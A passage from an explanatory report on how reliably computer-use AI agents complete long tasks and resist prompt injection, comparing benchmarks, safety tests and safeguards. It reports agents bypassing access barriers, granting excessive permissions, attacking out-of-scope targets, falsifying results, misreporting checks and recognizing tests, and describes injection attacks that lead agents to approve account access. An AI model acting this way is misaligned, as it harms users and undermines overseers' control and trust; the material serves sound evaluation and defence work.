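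However, a second attempt is rarely that independent of the first. Zhao cites a count in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. An agent that failed because it can't do something will probably fail again. If the second attempt at a block works only half the time, the chance of completing the whole task drops from 91% to 61%. The test may also miss errors, especially if the same model runs it and misreads the screen the same way twice.

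### Actions the agent cannot undo

Repairs and checkpoints both assume that the agent can put things back as they were. It can correct a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, close the wrong window or move a file back to its folder, but it can't undo an email that someone has already read. It may be able to ask for a payment back, but the refund depends on whoever received the money. A file in the recycle bin is easy to restore, while one deleted with a terminal command may survive only in a backup, if the user has one. Some actions can also be undone only for a short time. A mail program may allow a few seconds to cancel a message, which doesn't help if the agent notices the mistake thirty steps later.

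Some of the errors in OpenAI's Operator test were also hard to undo, so applying the same repair rate to every error is too optimistic. Suppose that five of the 100 steps are irreversible, and that the agent still repairs 80% of its errors on the other 95. The chance of completing the task drops only from 82% to 79%, but in about one run in twenty, the agent makes at least one mistake that nobody can undo. Someone who ran such a task every working day would have about one such run a month, and could easily miss the problem by looking only at the overall success rate.

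For these steps, errors have to be caught before the agent acts. If a person or program caught 80% of them, the risk would fall from about 5% of runs to 1%. Without a check, the agent would have to be 99.8% reliable on those steps to get the same result. Developers can also make some actions reversible, for example by having the agent save an email as a draft, move files to the recycle bin instead of deleting them, or schedule a payment for the following day so the user can cancel it.

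## Laboratory tests of long computer tasks

Researchers measure how often an agent makes mistakes by giving it tasks and counting the mistakes. They usually do this in a laboratory, where a wrong payment costs nobody any money. In the simplest tests nobody tries to mislead the agent, so a failure comes from the agent itself, an unclear task or a fault in the test.

### How a desktop benchmark works

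A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare models. A desktop benchmark needs a computer that researchers can reset, a request for the agent and a way to check the result. The computer is usually a virtual machine with programs and files already in place. Every attempt starts from the same saved copy, so one agent's mistakes can't affect the next attempt. When the agent stops or reaches its step limit, a checking program compares the final state of the machine with what the task required. It might read a cell in a spreadsheet or look for a sent message with the right attachment. It mostly ignores the steps the agent took.

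OSWorld works this way. Its first version has 369 tasks, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), and a typical one takes a person about two minutes. In June 2026 the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators published a much harder version, which they describe in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

In one task, the agent must submit a travel expense claim. It reads the rules in a PDF, finds receipts in a mailbox, matches them with bank charges and looks up the employee's details in an old report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The developers host their own copies of 31 websites because real sites change their layout and block automated visitors. A second AI model plays the user and answers questions from a fixed set of facts, so the developers can see whether an agent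 asks when it should.

OSWorld 2.0 scores agents in two ways. Its checker tests about 27 points per task on average, and the partial score gives credit for each point the agent got right. The strict score counts a task only if every point is right. An agent that fills in a whole expense claim but attaches the wrong receipt gets most of the partial credit and no strict credit.

Checkers make mistakes too. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the checker looks only at the stops, an agent can get credit for a driving route. A checker can also reject a correct answer over harmless formatting. To catch such faults, two people complete each OSWorld 2.0 task before release, and the developers study trial runs by several agents. An AI model grades results that need judgement, such as whether an email suits its recipient, and these make up 11.5% of the total score. *LongHorizon-Harness*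 (2026), a test of a new harness, used the same model for the agent, the simulated user and the evaluator. Such an evaluator might overlook errors it would make itself, although it controls only a small part of the score.

Because the checker looks at the final state, it can also miss damage the agent caused along the way. OSWorld 2.0 therefore includes separate checks for side effects in some tasks. In one of these tasks, an agent successfully uploaded a software project to a code-sharing site but included a secret key left in one of the project's files.

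### Scores in 2026

The older test has little room left to measure improvement. Claude Fable 5 scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the original OSWorld, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.7%, according to R&D World (2026). The June results on OSWorld 2.0 were far lower.

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | about $72 |
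| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | about $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | about $26 |

The agents succeeded less often on longer tasks, as expected if small errors compound. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. But length doesn't explain all the failures. Of the tasks a person can do in under half an hour, 44% were hard for the agents and only 11% were easy. Many of the hard ones involve things that people do without effort, such as closing a moving pop-up or checking whether an edited video looks right.

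Scores had risen a good deal by September. OpenAI lists Claude Opus 5 at 70.2%, between its own GPT-5.6 Sol (65.7%) and GPT-6 Astra (72.6%). These are partial scores on the tasks that work without internet access. Anthropic's release figures, which Tabbit reproduces, are 77.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 75.4% for Opus 5. OpenAI points out that Anthropic's system card used modified tasks and grading. Opus 5's two scores differ by about five points, more than the 2.4 points between Opus 5 and Astra under OpenAI's settings, so these figures can't be used to rank Fable 5.1 against Astra.

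A partial-credit score doesn't show how many tasks an agent finishes. In June, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.7 on partial credit, but Opus 4.7 completed five percentage points more of the tasks. For someone who wants an expense claim filed, the strict score, which counts only completed tasks, is the relevant one. An agent with a partial score of 73% may still leave a large share of claims for somebody to fix.

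Another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, has more than a thousand tasks from experts in 55 professional fields. Its checkers compare the agent's finished files with hidden reference answers. Astra scored 59.3%, Opus 5 55.5% and Sol 53.6%. Only about a third of the public tasks rely mainly on graphical programs, so the benchmark tests professional work more than the ability to operate such programs.

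The September models are no longer the newest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists computer use among the improvements.

### What a single success rate hides

Suppose two agents each complete 60% of the tasks in a benchmark. One is predictable and always succeeds on the same 60%, while the other is erratic and has a 60% chance of success on every task. If researchers ran each task eight times, the predictable agent would complete 60% of the tasks in all eight runs, and the erratic one would complete fewer than 2% in all eight. A user can learn which tasks to give the predictable agent, but needs to check the erratic one's work every time, even on tasks it has completed before.

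Real agents fall somewhere in between, as METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 showed. An earlier benchmark, τ-bench (Yao and colleagues, 2024), made repetition part of the score. Agents had to help simulated customers of a shop or an airline. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but it succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than 25% of them. These figures are a poor guide to today's desktop agents because the model is old and worked through direct connections instead of a screen. The method would still suit desktop tests; the analysis of agents' behaviour in *OSWorld 2.0*, for example, rests on one run per model.

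*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a 2026 paper by Rabanser and colleagues, treats consistency as one part of reliability and also measures whether an agent copes with small changes in its surroundings, whether its failures are predictable, and how severe they are. The researchers found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, so an agent can score higher on a benchmark without becoming much more reliable.

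A set of 108 tasks is also small, so chance alone could move a score such as GPT-5.5's 13% by several percentage points.

Detecting rare failures takes many more runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra before its release in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. At that lower rate, a tester who stopped after 100 runs would have a 67% chance of seeing no attacks. Even 500 runs without a failure would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.6%, which matters for an agent that millions of people use.

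### How agents fail without an attacker

When agents fail these tests, it is often because they lost track of what the user wanted and rarely because they can't click or write code. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to add approved purchases to a workbook. While it is reading one request, a chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the allowed suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed one of the approvals. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying data directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones.

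The developers attribute many such failures to memory. An agent gathers details early on, keeps them only in a compressed form and no longer has them when it produces the final document. Every model also spent less than 7% of its activity on recovery and repair. This figure measures effort rather than errors corrected, but agents that try so seldom seem unlikely to repair a large share of their errors. OpenAI has since given Astra an experimental way to keep notes during long programming tasks and search earlier parts of its work, so the memory weakness may be shrinking.

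Some agents continue when they should stop. One found that the machine had about 398 megabytes of disk space left, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio for a mixing task and filled the disk. Another repeatedly force-quit an office program and ignored its document-recovery warnings. Weaker agents submitted an incomplete application for an exchange-visitor form when they could have asked the user for the missing financial evidence.

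Shayegani and colleagues named this tendency "blind goal-directedness" in their 2025 paper *Just Do It!?*. They wrote 90 tasks with contradictory or impossible goals, ambiguous requests, or a context that made the request harmful. Agents using nine leading models showed the behaviour in about 81% of cases on average. The tasks were designed to provoke it, so the rate in ordinary work would be much lower.

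In a newer, similar test from OpenAI, an agent at work runs into a barrier, such as an "access denied" message, that it should respect. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI left out the safeguards that might have stopped the agent. OpenAI wrote the test after training had finished, so Astra can't have practised on it.

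An agent can also complete a task but do more than the user asked. *Towards Capable and Secure Autonomous Computer-Use Agents* (Mahdy and Rubio-Medrano, 2026) reports that agents installed unauthorized software in every run of certain tasks. In a newer example, from OpenAI's simulation of its own staff's programming work, the user wanted an hourly helper that would watch for failing code checks, fix them and merge the results under set conditions. Astra gave the helper access to every available action in the connected chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it. The user got the helper, but it had far more access than the job required, which violated the principle of least privilege.

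*OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of 216 runs and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14%. The paper treats this as a safety problem, but some of it may just be efficient, since a script that reads a table from a web page does the same job as scrolling through it. Using a script matters when the interface contains a warning or a limit that the script bypasses.

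Models now misread the screen less often. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate a control in a detailed screenshot, Astra got 92.7% right, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a correct reading can become out of date. In a booking task in OSWorld 2.0, a promotional pop-up drifts across the page. The agent identifies the close button in the screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. Better vision wouldn't prevent this error because the agent relies on a still screenshot.

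False reports are the hardest failure for a user to notice. OpenAI gave its models tasks that required a web search while the search tool was unavailable, and counted how often they didn't disclose this in their final answer. Sol left it out about ten times as often as Astra. In programming tasks that OpenAI selected to elicit dishonesty, Sol made misleading statements about its work roughly four times as often as Astra, for example by claiming to have run checks it hadn't.

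Apollo Research found a larger difference in a simulated research job. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. In answering some follow-up questions, Astra repeated its false claims to a person or withheld a correction. A user who leaves an agent alone for an hour and reads only its closing message depends on that message being true. A missed approval is a nuisance if the agent admits it, but if the agent reports the approval as done, the user may not find out until a supplier complains.

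### OpenAI's tests of unintended behaviour

Completion scores don't distinguish between an agent that leaves a spreadsheet unfinished and one that emails it to the wrong people. OS-Harm, a public benchmark from Kuntz and colleagues (2025), was an early attempt to count harmful outcomes. Some of its 150 tasks involve no malicious user or attacker, and the leading models of that year occasionally took unsafe actions even in those.

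OpenAI has an internal benchmark of business tasks, which it selected because they were likely to make agents misbehave. For example, an agent can expose confidential information, share a dashboard too widely or delete data. GPT-5.6 Sol produced an unintended outcome in 22.0% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 2.4%. With an automatic reviewer, a second model that can block actions, the rates were 4.3% and 1.8%.

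The OpenAI system card also reports workplace tests with messaging, email, sales and project-management programs. The instructions are ambiguous, the permissions are complicated and some of the files look alike, but every task can be completed safely. For these tests, OpenAI added a confirmation policy instead of a reviewer. The policy is a set of instructions on when the model should pause for the user's approval, such as before a purchase.

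| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-use safety benchmark, model alone | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Computer-use safety benchmark, with an automatic reviewer | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Workplace tests, model alone | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Workplace tests, with the confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious flags in simulated staff programming tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The safeguards helped Sol, the older model, far more than Astra. The reviewer removed about four fifths of Sol's unintended outcomes but only a quarter of Astra's. Astra's remaining mistakes may look reasonable to a reviewer too, but there were so few that chance could also play a part. The confirmation policy cut unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Astra leaked data about as often with the policy (4.5%) as without it (4.3%), perhaps because an agent has no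 reason to ask for confirmation when it doesn't recognize that it is about to disclose something confidential.

OpenAI ran the safety benchmark on Anthropic's models as well. Claude Fable 5.1 had unintended outcomes in 9.5% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 11.5% and Claude Fable 5 in 18.3%. These comparisons deserve some caution because OpenAI built the test and was already running it on Astra during training, when the results could still have influenced the model. OpenAI also used a simple harness without the protections its products normally have, so its customers don't use the models in that form.

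Because OpenAI looked for difficult cases, the benchmark and workplace rates are not estimates for everyday use. The programming figures are closer to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, had each model produce a new final turn, and used another model to flag serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Astra received 34 flags and Sol 73, although Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. The improvement from Sol to Astra is about ninefold on the hardest cases and twofold on this large sample of real requests. The twofold figure is probably the better guide to daily work, even though it comes from simulated tools and a single turn per task.

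Newer versions don't always do better. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. In September, Reuters cited OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). A test can support a decision like this if it reliably shows that one model behaves worse than another, even if it can't predict how often users will run into trouble.

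### Stakes, time and models that recognize a test

Laboratory tests use a copy of a bank, emails that nobody reads, and a simulated user who answers at once. Researchers can count wrong payments, but they can't tell whether a real bank would have blocked them or whether the recipient would have returned the money. Real users are also less patient than simulated ones and give vague answers or none, so an agent that asks sensible questions in a test may gain little from asking them at work.

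The tests are also short compared with the way people use an assistant. OSWorld 2.0 tasks take a person hours rather than weeks, and each attempt starts from a clean machine. On a user's own computer, mistakes persist, so a wrong address that an agent saves in the first week can misdirect an invoice in the third. Similarly, the simulation exposed the excessive permissions of Astra's hourly helper but ended before the helper could use them.

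A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. In OpenAI's simulation of staff programming tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of such recognition in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. In Apollo's tests, the share reached 50.6% at Astra's maximum reasoning setting. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way. Recognizing a test could also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered that the institute's cybersecurity exercises might be simulated, and it may have attacked outside targets because it thought they were part of the simulation.

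OpenAI tried to correct for this by excluding every programming task in which either model mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so open recognition of the test doesn't explain the improvement. But the correction depends on the models writing down their suspicions, and Astra can do much more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning.

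## Laboratory tests with hostile content

An agent that handles ambiguous requests and moving pop-ups well may still obey a stranger's instructions. To measure how often this happens, researchers put hostile text or images in the web pages, emails or files the agent reads during an ordinary task, then check whether it did what the attacker wanted, such as sending private data to an outside address.

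The result is an attack success rate, which, depending on the test, is either the share of attacks that worked or the share of scenarios in which at least one attack worked after a stated number of attempts. Neither figure measures how often users encounter attacks.

### How testers measure hijacking

The simplest tests run every model against the same fixed set of attacks. The results are easy to compare, but the sets become less useful as models improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, drops one such benchmark because Claude models had been at or near the top score for several releases. OpenAI has dropped two of its own for the same reason. Anthropic also warns that a fixed set can give a false sense of security, since a model may resist every known attack and still fail against a new one.

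An adaptive attacker changes its attacks in response to what the model does. It is often another AI system, such as Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI built its own, GPT-Red, and uses it for both training and testing, so a model that does well against GPT-Red may do so partly because it has learned to resist that particular attacker.

In an announcement about Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic says that human researchers "consistently outperform automated systems" at discovering creative attacks. AI companies pay professional red-teamers to attack systems and expose their weaknesses, and Gray Swan runs public contests. Attacks that succeed in a contest can become a fixed set for testing later models.

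The attack success rate also depends heavily on the number of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt per scenario will report a much lower rate than one who allows 200 and counts the scenario as lost if any of them works. Safeguards make a large difference too. Some tests cover only the model, while others add the protections of a finished product, such as probes that scan incoming material for hidden instructions. Anthropic publishes both kinds of figure for its browser tests, but Claude Cowork always runs with probes, so the figures without safeguards don't apply to Cowork customers.

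OpenAI also reports on "direct" injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of those attempts, but that is weak evidence of how it handles a hostile web page. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that the previous model had become better at resisting direct attacks, but that its results on attacks through outside content meant security still depended on the permissions and controls around the model.

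### ChatGPT agent in July 2025

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) shows that the model's resistance to attacks varied with the attacker's goal. In red-team scenarios in the visual browser, the model ignored irrelevant instructions meant to distract it in 95% of cases. It resisted 78% of attempts to make it send out data already in the conversation, but only 67% of attempts to make it first fetch private data and then send it out. Attacks of this last kind worked most often, even though each extra step needed to fetch the data gives the model another chance to detect the attack.

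The newer agent was not always safer than its predecessor, Operator. A version of Operator that used OpenAI's o3 model resisted 80% of the attempts to steal data from the conversation and 75% of the attempts to make it fetch data. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attacks, so the gaps between the two agents, of two and eight percentage points, could be due to chance.

In the agent's text browser, the model resisted 99.5% of irrelevant instructions and data-theft attempts. A program had generated those attacks, while the visual-browser tests came from scenarios that red-teamers had identified, so comparing the results can't show whether reading text is safer than looking at screenshots.

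All these figures are for the model alone. The product also had automated monitors and asked users to confirm certain actions, so fewer attacks would have succeeded against a customer. OpenAI didn't publish a rate for the whole product, so it is unclear how many fewer.

### Claude in code, on a desktop and in a browser

Anthropic's July system card reports separate tests for coding, desktop and browser use. In the coding and desktop tests, Shade made 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic had let it practise on the coding scenarios against earlier models. In the desktop test, it could refine its attacks against the test cases themselves. The browser test used attacks by professional red-teamers, with ten attempts per scenario. Anthropic ran the browser test in Cowork and chose environments where the agent always saw the attack.

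The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All figures are for models that reason at length before acting. The safeguards in the first two settings are probes. The browser setting uses auto mode, which combines probes with an automatic reviewer.

| Model | Coding (40 scenarios) | Desktop (14 scenarios) | Browser (129 scenarios) |
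|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 alone | 0.56% (13) | 0.54% (1) | 3.70% (11) |
| Opus 5 with safeguards | 0.18% (4) | 0.25% (1) | 0% (0) |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 7.03% (23) | 7.14% (7) | 31.5% (81) |
| Opus 4.8 with safeguards | 2.09% (15) | 5.11% (8) | 0.08% (1) |
| Sonnet 5 alone | 0.31% (7) | 2.25% (4) | 0.93% (9) |
| Sonnet 5 with safeguards | 0.09% (5) | 1.46% (4) | 0% (0) |
| Mythos 5 alone | 0.45% (8) | 0.82% (4) | 29.7% (71) |
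| Mythos 5 with safeguards | 0.41% (11) | 0.46% (3) | 0% (0) |

How well a model resists attack depends on the setting, so no single number describes it. Attacks on Mythos 5, a more capable model that Anthropic offers to fewer customers, succeeded in under 1% of attempts in coding and on the desktop but in almost 30% in the browser. Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 5 in the browser but worse on the desktop.

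Safeguards also helped far more in the browser than on the desktop. In the browser, auto mode reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from about 400 in 1,290 attempts to one. On the desktop, probes reduced the success rate of attacks on the same model by less than a third, and Shade still succeeded in eight of the 14 scenarios, compared with seven without probes. An attacker with 200 attempts can succeed even if most of them are blocked.

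A disagreement about Mythos 5 also stems from the choice of test. In June, Anthropic reported that the model had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objected that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic had played this down. Both claims can be true, because a model may resist one set of attacks better than its predecessors did and another set less well.

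Figures from different releases are also hard to combine. Anthropic's announcement for Opus 4.5 gives an attack success rate in the browser of 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The much higher 31.5% for the later Opus 4.8 is not directly comparable, because the earlier test used an automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment, while the later one used different environments and attacks written by people. The announcement does include one fair comparison, between the improved safeguards and those from the first release of the browser extension. On Opus 4.5, the older safeguards reduced the rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, so nearly all of the protection came from the newer ones.

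### The Gray Swan benchmark

The closest thing to a shared measure is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI companies. Contestants looked for attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, computer use and other tools. The attacks had to cause serious harm, such as stealing or destroying data, taking over a system or making a payment the user didn't intend. Anthropic used 1,130 of these attacks that tended to work on more than one model.

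A single attack on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 2.6% against Mythos 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. It was 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include safeguards, so safeguards can't explain Claude's lead.

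However, a fixed set of attacks favours models released after the contest, because the attacks were written against other models. Anthropic cautions that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can't be compared directly with the others, because contestants had attacked that model when they wrote the attacks.

OpenAI used the same benchmark for GPT-6 Astra in September, but with 1,810 attacks, including newer ones from a contest in April. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded against Astra in 8.5% of scenarios and against Sol in 27.0%. Sol's rate was 20.0% in Anthropic's run, so Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. Opus 5's rate was a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's run, and Astra's was about a third of Sol's in OpenAI's. This suggests that Opus 5 was more robust, assuming the additional attacks would have affected both models similarly.

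In OpenAI's own GPT-Red tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks through outside content, up from 96.23%. Failures fell by a factor of 18, compared with a factor of three on Gray Swan's benchmark. The Gray Swan figures allow 15 attempts, which narrows the gap between models, but Astra's training against GPT-Red may also explain some of the difference between the two results.

Another OpenAI test gave agents a browsing task without an internet connection. They could reach only a simulated message board, where instructions encouraged them to disclose private information or approve access they shouldn't. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke such behaviour, so Sol's rate is weak evidence of how it would behave in ordinary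 browsing.

Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. Both companies have released newer models since, and these figures may not apply to them.

### What repeated attempts add

An attacker who fails once can often try again. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, regardless of the scenario and earlier attempts, the chance that at least one of k attempts works would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. Each additional attempt would help the attacker, just as each additional step in a long task adds to the risk of an error.

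On Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attack attempt against Opus 5 succeeds 0.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3.0% of the time, but the reported figure is 2.0%. The same calculation overestimates the attacker's success in other tests too, often by much more.

| Test, without safeguards | One attempt | Attempts | Expected from the formula | Reported |
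|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.7% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
| Opus 5, desktop | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |
| Opus 4.6, desktop | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

Rounding may explain part of the gap in the first row. If the true rate for one attempt were 0.15%, the formula would give 2.2% after 15 attempts. The larger gaps must have another cause, most likely that attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and fail in others no matter how many attempts the attacker makes.

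A single weak scenario could explain Opus 5's result on Gray Swan's benchmark. If attacks never succeed in 27 of the 28 scenarios and succeed 5.6% of the time in the last one, the average success rate is 0.2% for one attempt and 2.1% for 15, very close to what Anthropic reported. Other mixtures would fit as well. The desktop test did show a similar pattern, since all the successful attacks on Opus 5 were in one of the 14 scenarios, where about one attempt in 13 worked.

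VentureBeat reported that an attacker succeeded on 17.8% of first attempts against Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, on a graphical desktop. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had a 17.8% chance of success in every scenario, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded in all of them within a few dozen attempts. The two later percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of scenarios in Anthropic's July desktop test. If the February test also had 14, the attacker failed all 200 attempts in three scenarios without safeguards and in six with them.

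A scenario can still be unsafe after 200 failed attempts. The success rate could still be as high as about 1.5% per attempt, and a better attacker might find an attack that works every time. The failures do mean that more attempts of the same kind would probably achieve little.

The average rate is therefore a poor guide to any one user's risk. Few attackers get 200 attempts at the same person, but one hostile web page can reach thousands of agents. If 10,000 agents read the page and 0.2% follow its instructions, the attacker hijacks 20 of them. If all 10,000 are doing the weak task in the example above, the attacker hijacks 560. An attacker who knows which tasks are weak can target pages that people visit for those tasks.

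Anthropic points out that its adaptive tests favour the attacker. Shade could practise on the test scenarios, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent and risks detection with each attempt.

### Approvals the user never asked for

Most of these tests look for obvious harm, such as theft or deletion. An attacker can also gain a great deal if an agent clicks "approve" on a consent screen meant for the account holder, because many online services then give another company's program access to the account, and that access continues after the agent has finished. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested whether text on one website could lead an agent to give this consent on another.

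Hossen built the websites on a private server and used an open-source browser agent with either Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page that also contained a short hostile note. In the other, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide, and the note supplied an outside address that would receive the account's future billing events. Without a defence, the agent approved the access or registered the address in all 73 runs. When a harmless note replaced the hostile one, the agent did not try to do either in any of 92 runs.

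GPT-5.5 failed in all 18 of its runs, yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against it only 20.8% of the time. The gap may be partly because approving access and registering addresses are normal office tasks. In the second scenario, the user had asked for setup work, though not with that address. Training a model to recognize theft may not help much with actions that are harmful only because the user didn't ask for them.

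Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorize access and that it shouldn't trust text on web pages. The attack still worked in 7 of 10 runs. On another version of the pages, whose addresses and code labelled the parties' roles, the same instruction reduced successful attacks to 1 in 10 runs. With ten runs each, the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference suggests that a defence can look strong in laboratory tests because the test pages reveal which party is the attacker.

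A check on the server worked much better. Before the agent started, the server received a list of what the user's task authorized, and it refused any request not on the list. The agent tried to make the forbidden change in all 70 attack runs, and the server refused every time. It allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it. The agent was still a confused deputy, but the server no longer accepted the signed-in session as proof of what the user wanted.

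In one variation, the user's task named one account and the page showed a request for access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve access to the wrong account in all five runs, and GPT-5.5 in none of eight. GPT-5.5 could evidently check a page against its task when the task included the relevant detail.

Even a blocked attack can reach the user through the agent's report. In 49 of the 53 runs where the server refused to grant consent, the agent's final answer advised the user to approve the access, which would complete the attack. In two others, it reported that the approval had gone through.

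The 73 out of 73 is not a general success rate, because each scenario used only one hostile note. With a differently worded, less prominent note on other pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved access in only 4 of 10 runs. A real service might also ask the user to log in again or confirm the approval elsewhere, which the test server didn't do. Neither model is among the newest. The server's check requires knowing that an agent is using the account and what the user asked for, and most services today have neither piece of information.

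### Whether prompt injection is solvable

OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this with Anthropic's finding of no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. These claims don't strictly conflict, since Anthropic measured how often a particular set of attacks works today and OpenAI was talking about ruling out every possible attack.

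The case for near-success in browsers rests more on auto mode than on Opus 5. The Decoder notes that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded with auto mode on, but 3.7% of attempts did without it. With auto mode, no attacks on Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 succeeded either, although without it attacks on Mythos 5 had succeeded in more than half of the scenarios. Only one of 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8 had succeeded. Two successive checks, one on what comes in and one on what goes out, can evidently protect even a model that is easy to mislead.

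This also suggests a way around the objection that training can't guarantee an agent will ignore a stranger's instructions while models don't firmly separate instructions from data. An automatic reviewer can recognize a harmful action even when the agent has followed such instructions, although the reviewer can also make mistakes.

The evidence for near-success is still thin. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, seeing none succeed would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. The sample isn't random, because it contains attacks that particular red-teamers thought of, and Anthropic doesn't say whether they could refine their attacks against auto mode itself. Attackers who know about both barriers may find actions that appear harmless enough to pass both, and the approvals in Hossen's study are a plausible candidate.

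Anthropic's results outside the browser are less reassuring. With probes on, Shade's attacks on Opus 5 still succeeded in one of the 14 desktop scenarios and four of the 40 coding scenarios. These tests didn't include the automatic reviewer, so they don't show whether the full auto mode would do as well in these settings as in the browser. In November 2025, when the attack success rate in its browser test was 1.4%, Anthropic wrote that a rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk.

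A check can also achieve a low attack success rate while blocking useful work. Hossen points out that a check that refuses every request would score perfectly on a test that counts only attacks, so Hossen also included tasks the check should allow. Anthropic's browser results count only attacks, so they don't show how often auto mode would stop an agent from sending an email the user wanted to send.

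The browser test is also nearly as saturated as Anthropic's earlier benchmark was when the company retired it. Three of the four models score zero with auto mode, so the test can no longer be used to compare those three or measure their further progress. A contest that rewarded people for successfully attacking the current product with its safeguards on would be more informative. Anthropic ran a live bug bounty against earlier models but was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when the system card came out.

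## Limits enforced by software

An automatic reviewer is also a model, so it can misjudge an action just as the agent can. Ordinary software can set limits that don't depend on a model's judgement. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's October 2026 announcement of a sandbox for agents, states the principle that "an agent cannot be its own security authority." For example, if the operating system refuses a program access to a folder, the program can't open it, whatever the model has read or decided.

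Software-enforced limits apply the principle of least privilege, but someone has to choose them before the task starts, and the software has to support them.

### A separate account on Windows

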